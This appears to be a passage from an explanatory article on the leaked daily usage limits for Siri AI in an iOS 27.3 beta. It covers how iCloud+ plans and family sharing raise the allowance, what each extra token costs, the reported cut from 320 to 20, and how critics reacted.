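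Users get an alert as they approach the limit and another when they reach it. Advanced requests then stop working until the allowance resets or the user moves to a larger plan, while everyday requests keep working. Velasco (2026), in *Your iPhone Gets a Daily Siri AI Cap Unless You Pay*, expects people used to conversations with Siri to find this a "significant downgrade", because the assistant will behave much as it did before.

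The allowance resets at around midnight local time, and unused requests do not carry over. MacDailyNews adds that the reset sometimes follows the region of the user's Apple Account or the time zone of whoever pays for the family's plan. If a parent in New York pays and a child is studying in California, the child might get a new allowance at 9 pm.

### What devices and family members share

The standard device limit applies to each device separately, so a person with an iPhone, an iPad and a Mac has three free allowances and cannot move unused requests between them.

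According to MacDailyNews, the extra access from iCloud+ is a single pool shared by all devices on the subscriber's account and any family members on the plan. Each device uses its own free allowance first and then draws on the pool, first come, first served. iMore's *I'd be mad about this if I used Siri* (2026) also stresses that family members do not each receive the full extra amount.

The words "up to" in Apple's table therefore matter, because a 2 TB plan gives five times the standard limit only to someone who has one device and doesn't share the plan. Each additional device has its own free allowance, but the pool stays the same size, so the plan adds less per device. One heavy user can also use up the pool in the morning, leaving the rest of the family with only their free allowances.

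Customers in some places cannot buy more access. iMore lists Brazil, the EU, the UK and South Korea as places where iCloud+ does not increase Siri AI use, and MacDailyNews adds China, where Siri AI is not available. A London subscriber to Apple's largest plan, 12 TB, who reaches the daily limit has to wait until midnight, as a free user does. Neither site explains the exclusions. The cheapest paid plan, 50 GB, brings no extra access in any country, though Gizchina presents this as an exception for Canada.

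### The leaked allowances

In late November pdfu published the allowances that the second iOS 27.3 beta appears to use. Gizchina reports them as follows.

| Feature category | Usage tokens per device per day, leaked |
|---|---|
| Siri AI | 20 |
| Image Playground and generative photo edits | 10 |
| Server model in Shortcuts | 5 |
| Other companies' apps | 5 |

A usage token here is one trip to Private Cloud Compute, unlike a token in language modelling, which is a piece of text. One question can need several trips, because the model may have to plan the task, wait while another part of the system runs a tool, and then write an answer from the result.

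The bookshop question uses two tokens. On the first trip to the server, the model presumably calls for a search for nearby shops and their opening hours. The results then go back to the server, and the model turns them into an answer. A free user could ask ten such questions a day.

A longer errand would use more tokens. If the request about Annika's party took four trips, 20 tokens would be enough for five such errands. Follow-up questions, one of the main attractions of Siri AI, presumably use at least one token each. Five questions in a row about restaurants, at two tokens each, would use half the daily allowance.

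*Apple tnie limity dla nowej Siri. Darmowi użytkownicy dostaną marne ochłapy* (Marteklas, 2026) reports that opening a new conversation with Siri in the beta uses at least one unit even if the user sends nothing, though this could be a fault in the test version. If Apple counted that unit on top of the two for the bookshop question, the free allowance would run out after six such questions in separate conversations instead of ten.

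The five-token limit for Shortcuts would affect automation most. An hourly shortcut that calls the server model once per run would stop working after its fifth run. On a 2 TB plan, with up to 25 tokens, it could run all 24 times if nothing else on the account used the pool. Apple sets limits by category, so the allowance for other companies' apps seems to cover all of them together. If so, one app could use all five tokens before the user opened another.

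Apple has confirmed none of these figures. They are more than a rumour, because pdfu found them in software Apple had distributed, through the same kind of inspection that led to pdfu's discovery in August. But numbers in a beta can be placeholders, and Apple says limits vary with demand and the complexity of a request.

pdfu also found that these allowances are active in only 16 regions, including the US, Canada, Australia, India, Japan and Mexico. Elsewhere, for example in the UK, devices take requests in batches from a general pool. This may be why iCloud+ does not help UK customers, who have no allowance for each feature that a plan could multiply. The match is imperfect, however. Apple excludes only a few places from the paid increases, so many countries must be outside both its list of exclusions and pdfu's list of 16. Apple may still have been adding regions to the beta.

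### The cost of extra tokens

The table uses the leaked figures to estimate what each plan provides if one device has the whole pool to itself. The last column shows the US monthly price divided by the number of daily tokens the plan adds to the free 20.

| Plan | US price per month | Siri AI tokens per day | Bookshop questions per day | Monthly price per extra daily token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
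| Free | $0 | 20 | 10 | – |
| 50 GB | $0.99 | 20 | 10 | No extra tokens |
| 200 GB | $2.99 | 40 | 20 | $0.15 |
| 2 TB | $9.99 | 100 | 50 | $0.12 |
| 6 TB | $29.99 | 200 | 100 | $0.17 |
| 12 TB | $59.99 | 400 | 200 | $0.16 |

The 2 TB plan is the cheapest per token. A subscriber who used all 80 extra tokens every day for a month would pay about 0.4 cents per token, or 0.8 cents for a bookshop question. Few people will use their full allowance every day, so each question will usually cost more.

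These prices attribute the plan's entire cost to AI use, although subscribers also get storage, privacy tools and the other iCloud+ features. A photographer who needs 2 TB for pictures anyway pays nothing extra for the tokens, while someone who uses only 30 GB and upgrades just for Siri pays the full price for them.

For current subscribers, the cost of each additional token matters more than the average cost per token. Moving from 50 GB to 200 GB costs another $2 a month and adds 20 tokens a day, so each additional daily token costs 10 cents a month. From 200 GB to 2 TB, each costs about 12 cents. The step from 2 TB to 6 TB is the worst value, adding 100 tokens for $20, or 20 cents each.

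### Whether Apple cut the allowance from 320

On 1 December AppleInsider reported that Apple was severely cutting Siri AI allowances, even for iCloud+ subscribers, and put the drop at 93 per cent for some users. The next day Chawake reported a cut of up to 94 per cent, from 320 requests a day to 20. Both percentages come from that same cut, which is 93.75 per cent before rounding.

#### The source of the figure

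Marteklas traces the 320 figure to a Reddit post by someone who analysed system logs from the second beta of macOS 27.3. iMore attributes it to pdfu and links to a summary on pdfu's site. The Reddit post may also be pdfu's. The many reports of the cut appear to go back to one analysis, so they are not independent confirmations.

Logs are fairly good evidence for the new limit because they record what the software did. They are weaker evidence for the old limit of 320. Marteklas attributes that limit to version 27.2, which MacRumors (2026) reported Apple had released for the iPhone and iPad on 26 October, but does not explain how logs from 27.3 revealed it. The analyst may have compared logs from both versions.

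Other evidence suggests that Apple was already enforcing some limit. In a post listed in Apple Developer Forums' *Posts under Machine Learning & AI topic*, a developer shared error messages showing that Private Cloud Compute had refused requests because of a rate limit on that user's device. The developer said the problem began with the public release of iOS 27 and had never occurred during the summer beta. The errors contain no reference to Siri AI, so they could come from a different feature, and they do not include the size of the limit.

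#### Requests and tokens

Chawake and iMore describe both the old allowance of 320 and the new one of 20 as requests. Marteklas describes the old allowance as 320 requests but the new one as 20 units, and says a complex request can use two or more units. If this is correct, the reports compare requests with units.

If the old system counted each question once, a free user could ask 320 bookshop questions a day before the change and 10 after it, a cut of 97 per cent. If the old system also counted trips to the server, the number of questions fell from 160 to 10, which is the reported 94 per cent cut. A third possibility is that the old count included everyday requests such as timers, in which case the cut in advanced requests would be smaller for people who set a lot of timers.

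The developer's error messages slightly favour the second reading. They come from the part of the system that communicates with Private Cloud Compute. That part handles individual trips and probably doesn't need to track how many make up one question. But the messages concern one developer's requests, and Apple may count Siri AI use differently.

#### What paying customers had before

Marteklas says that every user had 320 requests per device under version 27.2, whatever they paid for storage. Similarly, the developer on Apple's forum noticed no change after subscribing to the largest iCloud+ plan in the hope of a higher limit. Paying customers therefore seem to have had the same allowance as everyone else before 27.3, and most of them will also be worse off under 27.3 if the leaked figures are right.

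According to Marteklas, the shared pool adds 20 tokens a day on the 200 GB plan, 80 on 2 TB, 180 on 6 TB and 380 on 12 TB. These amounts match Apple's multipliers for a person with one device. The table below compares the old and new totals, assuming both use the same unit.

| Plan | One device: new total | Change from 320 | Three devices: new total | Change from 960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free or 50 GB | 20 | −94% | 60 | −94% |
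| 200 GB | 40 | −88% | 80 | −92% |
| 2 TB | 100 | −69% | 140 | −85% |
| 6 TB | 200 | −38% | 240 | −75% |
| 12 TB | 400 | +25% | 440 | −54% |

Only the 12 TB plan, which costs about $720 a year, would restore 320 tokens to a single device. No plan would restore the 960 tokens that someone with three devices had before. If the old allowance counted whole questions, and each question uses two tokens, 320 questions would now use 640 tokens, more than even the 12 TB plan provides for one device.

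Families would notice the fixed size of the pool even more. Six people with one phone each would share 120 free tokens a day, and a 2 TB plan would raise the total to 200. Split evenly, that would give each person about 33 tokens, while someone living alone would get 100 for the same price.

Marteklas also reports that the image allowance fell from 120 to 10 per device and the allowance for server models in Shortcuts fell from 140 to 5.

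Few people would have noticed the old limit, but the new one, if Apple keeps it after testing, would affect someone who has a couple of conversations with Siri over breakfast and needs help with several errands later in the day.

### The Macworld test

Mahmoud Itani of Macworld reached the limit after a handful of fairly light tasks, even with a 2 TB plan, according to Gizchina. This is the best-known report of an ordinary user running out, and it is hard to reconcile with the leaked figures. A device that didn't share the 2 TB pool would have 100 tokens. If a handful means eight tasks, each would have used more than 12 tokens, six times as many as the bookshop question.

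The shared pool is one possible explanation. If other devices or family members had already emptied it, Itani's device would have had only its own 20 tokens, and eight tasks at two or three tokens each would use between 16 and 24. The beta's charge for opening a conversation could have had a similar effect. The server may also not yet have been applying the 2 TB multiplier correctly, or some tasks that seem light to a user may require many trips.

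The Hungarian complaint on iTouch.hu also involves a 2 TB plan shared by a family. It mentions an iPhone, an Apple TV and other devices using the allowance at once, which would fit the explanation that a shared allowance had been used up. But the post resembles the Macworld account so closely that it may be a retelling, and it should not count as a second test of that explanation.

A proper test would use one device on an account with no family members, and record every request and when the warning appeared. Repeating it on a free account and a 2 TB plan would show the size of the free allowance and whether the multiplier works.

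### Reactions to the scheme

Many critics accepted the idea of a limit but objected to how Apple presented it. Hackett asked what the limits were and answered, "Who knows!" He called Apple's table a "Bezos chart", a joke about the Amazon founder's habit of showing graphs without numbers. The table lists one plan as giving ten times as much as another but leaves out the base amount. Gizchina's article on the leak likewise argued that charging for heavy use is fair because servers cost money, but hiding the numbers is not.

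Other critics questioned the quality of Siri AI itself. Viticci thought it funny that users had to worry about limits on models that were "quite bad" compared with the best available. Gizchina cited early reviews of Apple's new home display, the HomeView, that found Siri AI still failed at some basic tasks. Velasco, however, considered Siri vastly improved in most situations.

iMore collected comments from a discussion on Reddit. One person asked, "What are we paying extra for the hardware for at this point?" Another called metered use "so un-Apple". Some complained of slow answers or had gone back to the older Siri, while others were indifferent because they used Siri only for timers and alarms. One doubted that people used Siri often enough to run out. The comments are no guide to what most customers think, as iMore itself acknowledges, but the one about hardware identifies a real difference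 between Apple and its rivals. A person needs a fairly recent Apple device to use Siri AI at all, and may have bought it for that purpose.

Apple's defenders can reply that other AI companies also restrict the use of their servers. Viticci was not surprised that Apple had followed the rest of the industry. He noted that users of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, now appeal to one of its employees, Thibault Sottiaux, to reset the limits they have used up, and he imagined Apple customers one day begging John Ternus for the same favour. In June, Mark Gurman predicted paid limits "just like with ChatGPT", according to iDrop News. PhoneArena compared the prediction to Google's restrictions on its best Gemini features on the Pixel 10 Pro.

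This reply answers well the claim that metering is an abuse peculiar to Apple. Every company that runs a large model on its own servers has the same costs, and a free service with no limit would make light users pay indirectly for heavy ones. But the reply does not justify withholding the size of the allowance or make a small allowance generous. If the leaked figure is correct, ten questions about bookshops is a small daily allowance for an assistant that Apple designed for conversation.

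A tight limit could also hurt Apple. Marteklas argues that it gives people a good reason to open a competitor's app. Someone who reaches the limit at lunchtime can turn to another assistant on the same phone and may not come back to Siri at midnight. Apple will spend less on server time for those who leave, but they will also have less reason to buy a larger storage plan.

### The release of iOS 27.3

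MacDailyNews expected the public version of iOS 27.3 in early December, and Gizchina expected it sometime that month. Apple had given no date. On 2 December iMore still described iOS 27.3 as a beta. The reports of 1 and 2 December still gave the free Siri AI allowance as 20.

The public release may use different numbers, and Apple can change them again afterwards under its usage terms.
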